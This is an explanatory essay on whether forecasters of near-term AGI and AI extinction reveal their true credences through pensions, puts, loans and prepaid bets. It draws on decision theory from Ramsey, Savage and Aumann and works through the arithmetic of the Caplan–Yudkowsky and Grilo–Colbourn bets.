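# Do people who forecast AGI soon believe it? What their personal finances can show

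## The challenge to put money behind AGI forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many AI researchers have short timelines, meaning they think AGI is likely within about ten years, and some of them think it may kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% (Wiggins, 2026, *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, puts it above 50% (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*).

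Some economists have responded by asking about the forecasters' money. They argue that a person who truly expected the world to end or change beyond recognition by the mid-2030s would have an unusual pension, mortgage or brokerage account. In September 2026, an Irish Times columnist took up the question in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, asking whether to invest in a pension.

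The challenge relies on revealed preference, a method economists use to infer what people want or believe from what they choose. Suppose a homeowner says that the river will certainly flood next spring but turns down cheap flood insurance. The neighbours then have some reason to doubt the prediction, or at least to doubt that the homeowner believes it. They are trying to infer the homeowner's credence, which is the probability a person actually assigns to a claim, whatever they say.

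### The challengers and their tests

In October 2024, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, used the stock market as his test in *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. He addressed it to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has, many of whom worry about AI. Cowen admired how readily they master other fields but complained that he had never met one who understood finance as well. When he raised the idea of shorting the market, he wrote, he heard quick answers that dismissed the question without much thought.

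To short a share, a trader borrows it, sells it at today's price and buys it back later, profiting if the price has fallen. A trader who shorts a share at $100 makes $40 before costs if it drops to $60 but loses $150 if it climbs to $250, and there is no limit to the possible loss. With a put option, the buyer pays a premium for the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date, and can lose no more than the premium. When the fixed price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays out only in a crash.

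Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026 in the Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics*, suggesting that worried people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts. He wrote that "it is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul." He did not count owning shares in AI companies as evidence of belief, because they offer a normal return even to someone whose forecast is wrong.

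Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan would accept a bet or a loan as proof of belief. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes paying a pessimist up front in return for a larger sum if the world has not ended by 2030, and adds that no AI doomer he has met claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. In Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, he objects to using market trades as the test, as Cowen does, because the market may already agree with the forecaster. Someone who expects unemployment to fall to 4% has no special reason to buy shares if other investors expect the same and have already bid prices up, but can still win money from a friend who disagrees.

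The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience, in a talk that got laughs, that there was a 99% chance of AI driving humanity extinct in ten years or so. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom conceded that it was none of his business, but he suspected that the professor did not want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived. Bloom may well have been right, but he never found out what the professor did with his money, and people avoid questions about their savings for many reasons.

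### The inference in steps

The tests differ, but the same argument underlies them:

1. A person who gave a forecast the probability they state would make certain financial choices, such as buying puts, borrowing, or ceasing to save.
2. The forecaster has not made those choices.
3. So the forecaster does not really give the forecast that probability.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 2 is a factual claim, and it is false for some people. Soares said on a podcast from *The Atlantic* that he does not save for retirement. He still has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from a past job at Google, but Wilkins quotes him as saying that he has not contributed to it for a decade. He also said that he does not think extinction is inevitable, which fits poorly with a headline about being "so sure". Most forecasters publish nothing about their finances, so an outsider who asserts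 step 2 about them is usually guessing.

Most of the dispute concerns step 1. What people would do with their money depends on their beliefs, but just as much on what they want, whom they support, what a bank will lend them and which other futures they consider possible. The size of the stated probability matters too. If the chance of extinction is 10%, there is still a 90% chance that a pension will be useful, but at the 99% that Bloom's professor gave, that chance falls to 1%. A pension is therefore puzzling in the professor's case but hardly so in Hubinger's. The Irish Times made a similar point in a line below its column, putting the odds of human survival to 2030 at almost 90%.

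Step 1 is also easier to defend if "would" is changed to "would probably", but this weakens the conclusion. Holding no puts and making ordinary pension contributions is then some evidence that a forecaster doesn't believe the stated probability. The larger the share of sincere forecasters who would have done the same, the weaker that evidence is.

### Sincerity, consistency and accuracy

If the argument succeeds against a particular forecaster, it shows that they are insincere, meaning that the probability they state doesn't match their credence. It doesn't show whether they act consistently with their credence or whether their forecast is accurate. Cowen mixes these questions in a single sentence at the end of *Mistakes in financial economics*, where he suggests that people decline to buy puts because their intuitions "realize" that AI "really won't be that bad after all". People can only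 realize what is true, so by using that word he goes from an observation about portfolios to a claim about hidden beliefs and then to a claim about the future of AI.

A person can easily be sincere, consistent or right without being all three. A smoker can believe the warning on the packet and still smoke, which makes the smoker sincere but, by most standards, inconsistent. A salesman can exaggerate a flood risk he does not believe in, and the flood can still come. Even a forecaster who is both sincere and consistent can be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls the many religious believers who expected Judgment Day soon, often on a set date, and who often made poor decisions because of it. Their belief was sincere, but Judgment Day did not come. Likewise, Soares's neglected 401(k) is some evidence about Soares and almost none about AI.

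People can also show sincerity without money. Sean Goedecke's blog post *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (September 2026) points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on the danger, has published on it since at least 2008, long before anyone could have suspected a plan to raise an AI company's share price. Goedecke is not defending his own view, since he calls the forecast "too silly to credit". His evidence is good against the charge that the idea is a recent publicity stunt. It is weaker on the point Cowen and Caplan care about, because a long public record shows that a group takes an idea seriously but not whether a given member's credence is 5% or 50%. It also covers only the people who were there early.

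One of Cowen's arguments is about accuracy and doesn't depend on what anyone owns. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he asks why some people believe so strongly now that AI will seize control before the public or the markets notice anything, if the evidence to come will persuade nobody else. That is a fair question about their reasons. Cowen ends the post with a guess about their motive, that fear of a dramatic end is "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". He says he generally dislikes psychoanalysing opponents, and his only evidence for the guess is the number of financial errors he thinks they make.

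Market gains and losses do not quickly show whether a forecast is accurate either. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. Cowen wrote in *The Free Press* the following month that he did not find the loss particularly worrying for AI's progress.

### Different forecasts, different finances

People who say "AGI is coming soon" may hold any of several forecasts, which call for different financial behaviour. The boom forecast is that AI will cause economic growth far above anything on record. The extinction forecast, often called p(doom), is that AI will kill all or nearly all people by some date. A third forecast is that AI will put a large share of workers out of their jobs. Many people hold a mixture of these. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a smaller, serious chance that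 it kills everyone. He concludes that shorting would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen suggests holding shares and adding a few cheap puts.

The political writer Matthew Yglesias thinks that mixtures like this one are the standard view among people who worry about AI. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, breaks the view into two claims: AI will transform the economy, and this brings a nontrivial chance of extinction. He writes that they base their policy proposals on the extinction claim but invest mainly on the transformation claim. The tips he has heard from them were mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some of them recommend call options on index funds, which pay off if the whole market rises fast. On this reading, the investors who disagree with them most are those who think AI is a bubble.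 Cowen doesn't think that. When a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". He and the people he challenges largely agree about the boom and disagree about the risk of extinction, which is a problem for a test that relies on falling share prices.

*AGI and the EMH*, an essay about AI and the efficient market hypothesis (roughly, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know), argues that a growth boom and a risk of extinction would both raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later, or to die soon, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. When people save less and want to borrow more, lenders can charge higher rates.

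The prospect of job loss has the opposite effect. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack* summarises a widely read piece of fiction from 2026, written as a financial memo from June 2028. In it, layoffs first raise profit margins and push the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to 8,000, while real wage growth collapses. A worker who believed that story would want savings, little debt and some shares.

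| Forecast | Saving | Borrowing | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | Less, if one's own income will rise; more, if the gains will go mainly to owners of capital | More, against higher future income | Shares and call options; few long-term bonds at today's fixed rates |
| Human extinction | Less, in proportion to the chance of dying before the money is useful | More, with repayment due as late as possible | Puts, if markets will fall well before people die; otherwise no asset helps |
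| Mass loss of jobs | More, to replace wages | Less, because the debt may outlast the salary | Shares in firms that profit from cheaper labour, perhaps with puts against a later slump |
| Boom with some risk of extinction | Somewhat less | Somewhat more | Mostly shares, perhaps with a few puts |

"Acting on short timelines" can mean several different behaviours. Someone who fears both extinction and a long spell without work may leave their pension contributions unchanged, because the first fear is a reason to save less and the second is a reason to save more. Someone who stops saving might be pessimistic about survival or might expect an economic boom, and an observer with only their bank statements could not tell which. The challengers have not agreed on a test either. A November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, later reprinted by an investment site as *Do negative potential effects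 of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), collected their proposals, which included shorting the market, buying AI shares, spending more and giving up on retirement saving. A forecaster who met one of these demands could easily fail another.

### The main replies

People who defend the forecasters have five main replies, and each of them targets step 1.

- **Risk aversion:** a person who prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff may turn down a bet or a trade that looks favourable on their own forecast.
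- **Limits on borrowing:** banks lend against income and collateral, and pension rules lock money away, so many people could not spend their future wealth early even if they wanted to.
- **Hedging across scenarios:** a forecaster who thinks doom likely still has to live in the futures where it does not come, which is part of what Mowshowitz means by saying that normal life is worth living.
- **Altruistic spending:** someone who thinks a catastrophe is preventable may put spare money and working years into preventing it, and have little left over for bets or a last spree.
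- **Social conformity:** people tend to save, insure and invest as their colleagues do, partly because odd behaviour costs them trust and partly because some sincere beliefs never guide action at all.

Forecasters who appeal to conformity concede the most. Someone who keeps up pension contributions out of habit can defend their sincerity, but only by admitting that their actions do not follow from their beliefs. Risk-averse or cash-strapped forecasters do not have to admit this, because they can claim to be perfectly consistent.

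## Why a financial choice does not reveal a belief by itself

The challengers rely on an idea about a century old, that people's bets show how strongly they believe things. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which the believer will bet on it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar definition in lectures in Paris in 1935, published as *La prévision* (1937). Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, names a single forerunner, a 1924 book review by the French mathematician Émile Borel.

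Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI causes an economic boom by 2036 and nothing otherwise. If a person would pay up to 20 cents for the ticket and sell it for anything more, then on this account their credence in the boom is 20%. That price is their betting quotient. Suppose someone else would pay 60 cents for the ticket and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if the boom does not come. They would spend $1.20 to collect exactly $1. Betting quotients are coherent when no opponent can combine bets into a sure loss like this one. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that betting quotients are coherent if and only if they satisfy the laws of probability.

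*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that this theorem measures value in money, so a dollar has to be worth the same to the bettor whatever happens. Ramsey thought the betting method was fundamentally sound but inexact, partly because an extra dollar matters less to the rich and partly because some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it.

Ramsey's remedy was to measure beliefs and desires together, though according to Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he never fully worked out the details. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle but does not mind whether heads wins the holiday and tails the bicycle, or the reverse. Their credence in heads must then be one half. Bets on the coin show how much more they value one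 prize than another, and an observer can use those values to work out their credence in other things. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, looks for a version that does not need ethically neutral propositions. Extinction is a hard case for either version, because an observer would have to learn how much the person values $100 in a world where everyone is dead, and a bet on a coin cannot offer that as a prize.

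### When a small bet is worth taking

Suppose a bet wins G dollars if some event happens and loses L dollars if it does not, and let p be the bettor's credence in the event. Marginal utility is how much one more dollar is worth to a person in a given situation. Write m_W for the bettor's marginal utility if the bet wins and m_L for their marginal utility if it loses. When the sums are small, each dollar won or lost matters about as much as the next. The chance of winning therefore adds about p × G × m_W to the bettor's expected utility, and the chance of losing takes away about (1 − p) × L × m_L. The bet is worth taking when

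p × G × m_W > (1 − p) × L × m_L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × G × m_L gives

[p / (1 − p)] × [m_W / m_L] > L / G

An observer knows L and G and can see whether the person takes the bet. But the left side is the product of the person's odds on the event and the relative value of a dollar if it happens. Someone who thinks a boom likely and expects to have little use for extra money afterwards can make the same choice as someone who thinks it unlikely and expects to need the money. Offering more small bets on the same event at different odds measures the product more precisely but does not separate the two factors.

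Suppose a woman will pay at most 20 cents for the ticket on an AI boom. At that price she stands to gain 80 cents or lose 20, so the right side is 20/80, or one quarter. Everyone in this table would name the same price.

| Her situation if the boom comes | Value of a dollar then, compared with no boom | Credence that fits a price of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes her job and she needs the money | 2 | 11% |
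| Her finances do not change | 1 | 20% |
| She is much richer | 1/4 | 50% |
| She is so rich that money hardly matters | 1/16 | 80% |

For the woman who will be much richer, the expected gain is 0.5 × 80 × 1/4 = 10 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 × 1 = 10, so she is indifferent. If she had publicly put the chance of a boom at 50% and then refused the ticket at 25 cents, an economist might wrongly accuse her of exaggerating.

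A homeowner who predicts a flood but turns down cheap insurance is much easier to interpret, because the insurance pays out when money is scarce. Suppose $200 buys $10,000 of cover. If a dollar is worth the same with or without a flood, the policy is worth buying for anyone who puts the chance of a flood above 2%. If a dollar is worth twice as much after a flood, the threshold falls to about 1%. Refusing the policy is then strong evidence that the homeowner does not expect a flood. The same reasoning applies to a worker who fears losing a job to AI, but not to someone who expects AI to make them rich or kill them.

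In the limiting case, the bettor is dead if the bet wins and has nobody left to provide for, so m_W is zero. The left side of the condition is then zero for any prize and credence, so no odds make the bet attractive. For example, a person who is 99% sure of extinction should turn down a bet on it even at odds of a million to one.

The same person should also be happy to bet against their own forecast. They could promise to pay $1,000 if humanity dies out in return for $1 if it survives, because they would have no use for the $1,000 after extinction. An observer who inferred their credence from this bet would conclude that they were almost certain humanity would survive. If the winnings arrive while people can still spend them, however, m_W is above zero and the bet can again provide some information about what they believe.

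### The operation on Mrs. Smith

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a dollar depends on which future comes about. This makes it difficult to infer beliefs from choices, which became a standard problem through an exchange of letters between the American statistician Leonard Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage had listed conditions on a person's choices, which he called postulates. If the choices meet them, an observer can work out a utility for each consequence and a single probability for each event. On 8 January 1971, Aumann sent Savage a counterexample in a letter, which the economist Jacques Drèze later printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage* (1987).

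In Aumann's example, Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Even if he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, he would rather bet on her survival than on her death, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who looked only at his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to live than to die.

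Savage replied that the prizes needed a fuller description. "$100 with Mrs. Smith alive" and "$100 with Mrs. Smith dead" are different consequences, and each can have a fixed value. But Savage's theory makes every consequence available in every state, so Mr. Smith would have to rank bets that pay "$100 with Mrs. Smith alive" if she dies. Savage conceded that it might seem grotesque to say he would not mind being hanged so long as it did not damage his health or reputation, but he thought such language worth adopting for the sake of the theory.

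Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In the first, he would become more cautious. He values x dollars at x while she lives, but would value them at the square root of x after her death. He can bet on her death, which he thinks is 50% likely, or on an event in which she survives, which he thinks is 10% likely. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. If the prize is $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death instead. Savage's postulates rule out this switch, so an observer who saw it would know that his bets were a bad guide to his beliefs. His bets would also reveal this problem if he were an ascetic who, after her death, would turn to prayer and prefer less money to more.

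The other two reactions give an observer no such warning, because Mr. Smith's choices satisfy all the postulates. If he were downhearted after his wife's death, he would carry on with his life but enjoy every dollar half as much. An observer who followed Savage's method would conclude that he gives her a two-in-three chance of surviving, when he really thinks the odds are even. If he were devastated, he would care about nothing after her death, and the observer would conclude that he gives her death zero probability. A person who bets on extinction is formally in the same position as the devastated Mr. Smith. A challenger who concludes from a forecaster's refusal to bet that they put no real credence in doom makes the same mistake as the observer.

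A short calculation explains these cases. For each possible future, we can multiply the person's probability by any positive number and divide their utility by the same number. Once we rescale the probabilities to add up to one, the new beliefs and tastes predict exactly the same choices as the old ones. Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer only one thing about a person's beliefs from their choices, which is that they give a probability above zero to any event in which they care what they receive. By that standard, buying a ticket on AGI shows only that the buyer does not think AGI is impossible.

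*State-Dependent Utilities* (Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, 1990) uses a currency example to show that the same choices can fit different beliefs. In a simplified version, the dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen next year, and a trader who cares only about dollars thinks the two equally likely. She values a ticket that pays $1 in the first case the same as one that pays $1 in the second, so an observer who measures value in dollars infers a credence of 50% in each. If the tickets pay 100 yen instead, she values the first more, because 100 yen is worth $1 in the first case but only 67 cents in the second. An observer who measures value in yen, and assumes that a yen is always worth the same to her, infers credences of 60% and 40%. The observers can't tell from her choices which currency has a constant value to her. The same problem arises when people bet dollars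 on AGI, since nobody knows what a dollar will buy after an AI boom or how much people will still want it.

### What would separate belief from taste

One remedy is to choose bettors whom the event affects only through the bet. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 paper by Kadane and Robert Winkler that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reprinted in 1999, examines this remedy for three ways of getting a probability from an expert. In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance. A scoring rule pays experts according to how accurate their stated probability is. In the promissory note method, the expert names a price for a ticket like the one above.

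If the expert values money in proportion to its amount, all three methods recover the true credence. If not, the lottery still recovers it as long as the expert has no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. The other two methods need both that condition and very small payments. If the expert has other stakes and doesn't value money proportionately, all three methods can give the wrong credence. A meteorologist with no weekend plans can meet the no-stakes condition for a bet on Saturday's rain, but nobody can meet it for a bet on human extinction, and few people could for a bet on an AI boom.

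Their most extreme results come from a market at equilibrium, where investors with different beliefs can put the same value on one more bet. Suppose two investors can buy and sell tickets on a boom at 30 cents. One thinks a boom is 60% likely and buys until she has so much riding on it that another ticket is no longer worth 30 cents to her. The other thinks it is 10% likely and sells until he no longer wants to sell more. If offered one more small bet, both will name a fair price of 30 cents. Their existing holdings reflect their beliefs, but the price they name for the extra bet reveals only the market price.

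Another remedy is to measure taste separately. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) proposes axioms that yield beliefs and state-dependent utilities together. The method uses a person's actual preferences and also the preferences they would have if the possible futures had stipulated probabilities. Because the theorist supplies those probabilities, these hypothetical preferences carry information about taste. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (Karni and Philippe Mongin, 2000) objects that the stipulated probabilities are arbitrary and that the method does not guarantee a unique answer about the person's real beliefs.

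An alternative system by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler can separate a person's beliefs from their utilities, and they generalised it in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016). Besides making ordinary choices, the person ranks lotteries whose outcomes combine a prize with a state, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed". If these rankings agree with the person's ordinary preferences within each state, a theorist can work out the utilities from the rankings and then use them to infer the beliefs from the ordinary choices.

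An interviewer might ask a forecaster to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether the boom comes by 2036, and then ask whether she would rather have $100 if it comes or $25 if it does not. If she has no preference, a dollar after the boom is worth a quarter as much to her as a dollar without one. Her price of 20 cents for the ticket then points to a credence of 50%, as in the third row of the table.

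For the challengers, the weakness of this method is that it relies on what the forecaster says, because nobody can offer her a choice between a world with a boom and a world without one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences of this kind, which no choice could express, so none can stay within the revealed-preference method. This is a problem for Cowen and Caplan, who look at people's money because they do not trust what people say, but cannot interpret it without trusting what people say about how much they would value money after a boom. They could fairly answer that a forecaster has less reason to misreport this than to misreport how likely she thinks the boom is. That may be true of most people, but a forecaster who knew what the interviewer was trying to find out could slant either answer.

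Even this method cannot measure how likely someone thinks a future is if they do not care what they receive in it. The interviewer can discover that they do not care, and so can tell a husband who would be too devastated by his wife's death to care about money from one who is certain that she will live. But the interviewer cannot learn how likely the first husband thinks her death is. Similarly, bets that pay out only after everyone has died cannot show how likely someone thinks that outcome is, no matter how many are offered.

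### Betting as a measure and as a definition

Some readers of de Finetti say that a credence is just a readiness to bet at certain odds, which is a stronger claim than the challengers need. On that view, someone who will not bet on doom lacks the belief by definition, regardless of how much they value money.

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against the view that a credence, or degree of belief, consists in preferences among bets. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but who finds no bet on it appealing because he does not prefer any outcome to any other. If such a monk is possible, the view is false. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating credence as a basic notion that people understand through its connections with evidence, reasoning and action, though none of these alone defines it. A defender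 of the betting view could reply that a creature with no preferences would have no beliefs either, but the defender seems to bear the burden of proof, since the monk's confidence is easy to imagine.

In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss another difficulty. A person's credence in a claim can differ from their credence that the claim would be true if they bet on it. Suppose a prominent safety researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of a major AI disaster by 2030, but also thinks that a large public bet on it would frighten companies into taking more care. The odds she would accept reflect the lower chance she expects once the bet is public. In a simpler example from Drèze, an archer who stands to win $100 by missing the target may miss on purpose, so the bets he accepts are poor evidence of his skill or his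 confidence in it.

These objections are weaker against someone who uses betting only to measure belief, not to define it. A measure can be useful even if it sometimes misleads, as a thermometer does in direct sunlight. Cowen and Caplan can accept the monk example and still reply that most forecasters are not monks. But they cannot claim that someone who doesn't bet lacks the belief by definition.

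### How several choices can narrow the range

The method is easiest to defend when it uses several choices together instead of treating one as decisive. An observer who has some idea of a person's tastes, and can see several choices that pay off in different circumstances, may still be able to rule out much of the range of possible credences without finding the exact one.

In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) note that theorists have long held that a reported probability can be treated as a person's belief only under strong assumptions or after a correction, and that many experimenters ignore this. In the laboratory, they used people's choices among gambles with known odds to estimate their attitudes to risk, then corrected their reported probabilities for those attitudes. The corrected probabilities differed significantly from the reported ones.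 The method works well when the bettor's life does not depend on the event. For AGI, an observer would still have to make assumptions about how much someone will want money after a boom, because laboratory gambles today cannot show that.

Those assumptions need not be precise. Suppose the observer of the woman with the 20-cent ticket assumes only that a dollar after the boom will be worth between a tenth and three times as much as a dollar without it. Her credence then lies between about 8% and 71%. That range is wide, but it excludes a forecast of 90%.

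Suppose she also thinks no boom can come by 2036 unless AI companies' revenue passes a certain mark by 2034, and that passing the mark would not in itself change her need for money. If she will pay at most 30 cents for a second ticket that pays $1 when revenue passes the mark, her credence that it will pass is about 30%, leaving interest aside. Her credence in the boom cannot be higher, so it lies between 8% and 30%. If she has publicly given a boom a 60% probability, the 20-cent price is consistent with that forecast, but the 30-cent price is hard to reconcile with it. She could still object that passing the mark would make her expect riches soon, so a dollar would already matter less to her by then and 30% would be too low an estimate of her credence. But for this to explain the gap between 30% and 60%, the news alone would have to cut a dollar's value to her by more than two thirds.

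Financial choices therefore reveal beliefs best when they pay off before the AI boom or disaster changes what money is worth. Small bets on early signs of AGI can do this, as can Caplan's arrangement, in which the pessimist gets the money now and repays it only if the world still exists.

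## Bets on extinction and on explosive growth

In Caplan's bets on the end of the world, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays the money with a premium if the world has not ended by an agreed date.

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, explained the arrangement in a post for the economics website Econlib (2012). He took the case of someone who is confident that US government bonds will be worthless in twelve years:

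1. The pessimist finds someone who disagrees and gets $1 from them today.
2. The pessimist can spend the dollar straight away.
3. If the bonds are worthless twelve years later, the pessimist owes nothing.
4. If the bonds are fine, the pessimist pays back $2, or perhaps $4 if they put up no collateral.

Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things go well. The optimist expects to get the money back and can treat the deal like any other investment. Turning $1 into $2 over twelve years is a return of about 6% a year, and turning it into $4 is about 12%. The extra return compensates the optimist for the risk that the pessimist won't pay, which Jones considered the real obstacle.

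Yudkowsky had proposed something similar years earlier. In his version, a person who expects gold to become worthless in 2020 receives an ounce a year until then and, if gold still has value, pays back two ounces a year for the next decade. Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason, objected that a market in such contracts would only reproduce interest rates, which depend both on people's beliefs about the future and on how much they prefer having things now. The two are hard to separate. In *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Jones's post, one participant called Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown".

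### Three prepaid bets on AI

At least three pairs of people have made prepaid bets on whether AI will kill everyone. In each bet, the repayment is double the original sum, adjusted for inflation.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 |
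| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 |

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the 2017 bet, and Caplan published them. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at the deadline. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AGI under their control.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, the following month. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and would lead to doom with a probability of about 90%, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come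 to think animal welfare was a better cause. He wanted to bet with someone very worried about AI so that he would have more to give to animals later.

Caplan thought his 2026 bet with Colbourn was a much better deal than the one with Yudkowsky because he would double his money in less than four years. He added that people worried about AI should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. He also wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until then, but Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan in one.

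### The credence each bet requires

A pessimist who takes X today and owes Y after T years must compare the two sums at some interest rate. Let r be the real rate, after inflation, that the pessimist can earn on savings. Then Y / (1 + r)^T is the amount they would have to set aside today to cover the debt. If p is their credence that extinction will come before the deadline, they have a 1 − p chance of having to pay. They break even when

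X = (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^T

and therefore when

p = 1 − X × (1 + r)^T / Y

This assumes that the pessimist will certainly pay if alive, and values a dollar as much at the deadline as today.

Yudkowsky's bet had 13 years to run. At a real interest rate of 5%, (1.05)^13 is about 1.886, so

p = 1 − (100 × 1.886) / 200 ≈ 0.06

Grilo counted 3.67 years for his. (1.05)^3.67 is about 1.196, so

p = 1 − (10,000 × 1.196) / 20,000 ≈ 0.40

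Yudkowsky's side was therefore worth taking for anyone who thought extinction by 2030 was more than 6% likely. Colbourn's side was worth taking only if he thought extinction by the end of 2027 was more than 40% likely. The threshold for his bet with Caplan is between 39% and 42% for any starting date in 2026.

The thresholds differ because money has longer to grow in 13 years than in four. The longer bet is also much more sensitive to the choice of interest rate.

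| Real interest rate | Threshold for Yudkowsky | Threshold for Colbourn in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 8% | None | 34% |

If Yudkowsky invested the $100 at 8% a year, he could pay Caplan in 2030 and keep a profit, so he could gain from the bet without fearing AI. Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

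Yudkowsky did not present the bet as a measure of his credence either. In a comment on Caplan's post, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet against him on the end of the world, to take advantage of both records, and stressed that this did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. Another commenter pointed out that the sums were trivial compared with either man's income.

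A third commenter described a bet on much harsher terms. They paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and he will owe them $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet favours Yudkowsky only if he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely. He plainly does not doubt that superintelligence will come, so such doubt could not be his reason for thinking the outcome that unlikely.

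Colbourn's 2024 bet seems to reveal more than Yudkowsky's with Caplan. He put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%. The expected repayment was then worth about €8,400 in 2024, so he could expect to gain about €1,600. Someone who put the chance at 5% would have expected to lose about €5,900. The bet would therefore distinguish well between these two people if neither had another way to get €10,000.

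### Why a prepaid bet resembles a loan

When Caplan announced his bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Scott Sumner commented that it was just a loan, apart from the publicity. He asked whether the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* gives an example in which an optimist pays $100 today and receives $200 in ten years. These are the same payments as on a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. Lenders call a similar arrangement a balloon loan and usually want land as security.

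Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection to Colbourn's bet in the thread under Grilo's post. He thought Colbourn should have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later. That would have been cheaper than paying €20,000 plus inflation. If AI killed everyone first, Colbourn would owe nothing in either case.

The objection holds however likely the pessimist thinks extinction is. If the pessimist can borrow X at a real rate of i, the expected repayment is (1 − p) × X × (1 + i)^T on the loan and (1 − p) × Y on the bet. Both contain the factor 1 − p, so whichever is cheaper for someone who gives extinction a 1% chance is also cheaper for someone who gives it a 90% chance.

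When the bet is cheaper than a loan, even an optimist should want the pessimist's side, because the cash could pay off more expensive debts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for his short timelines, once took $1,000 in return for a promise to pay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. A premium of 10% over several years is so low that many people with no view on AI would have accepted the same terms.

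When the bet is more expensive than a loan, an optimist would refuse it, so accepting it is some evidence that a person is a pessimist. But a pessimist should also refuse it if they can still borrow more cheaply elsewhere. One commenter concluded that "no beliefs make this rational for Greg." Grilo replied that a pessimist should borrow from banks until any further loan would cost as much as the bet, and then use both. On his view, a pessimist who turns down the bet because loans are cheaper should be taking out more loans.

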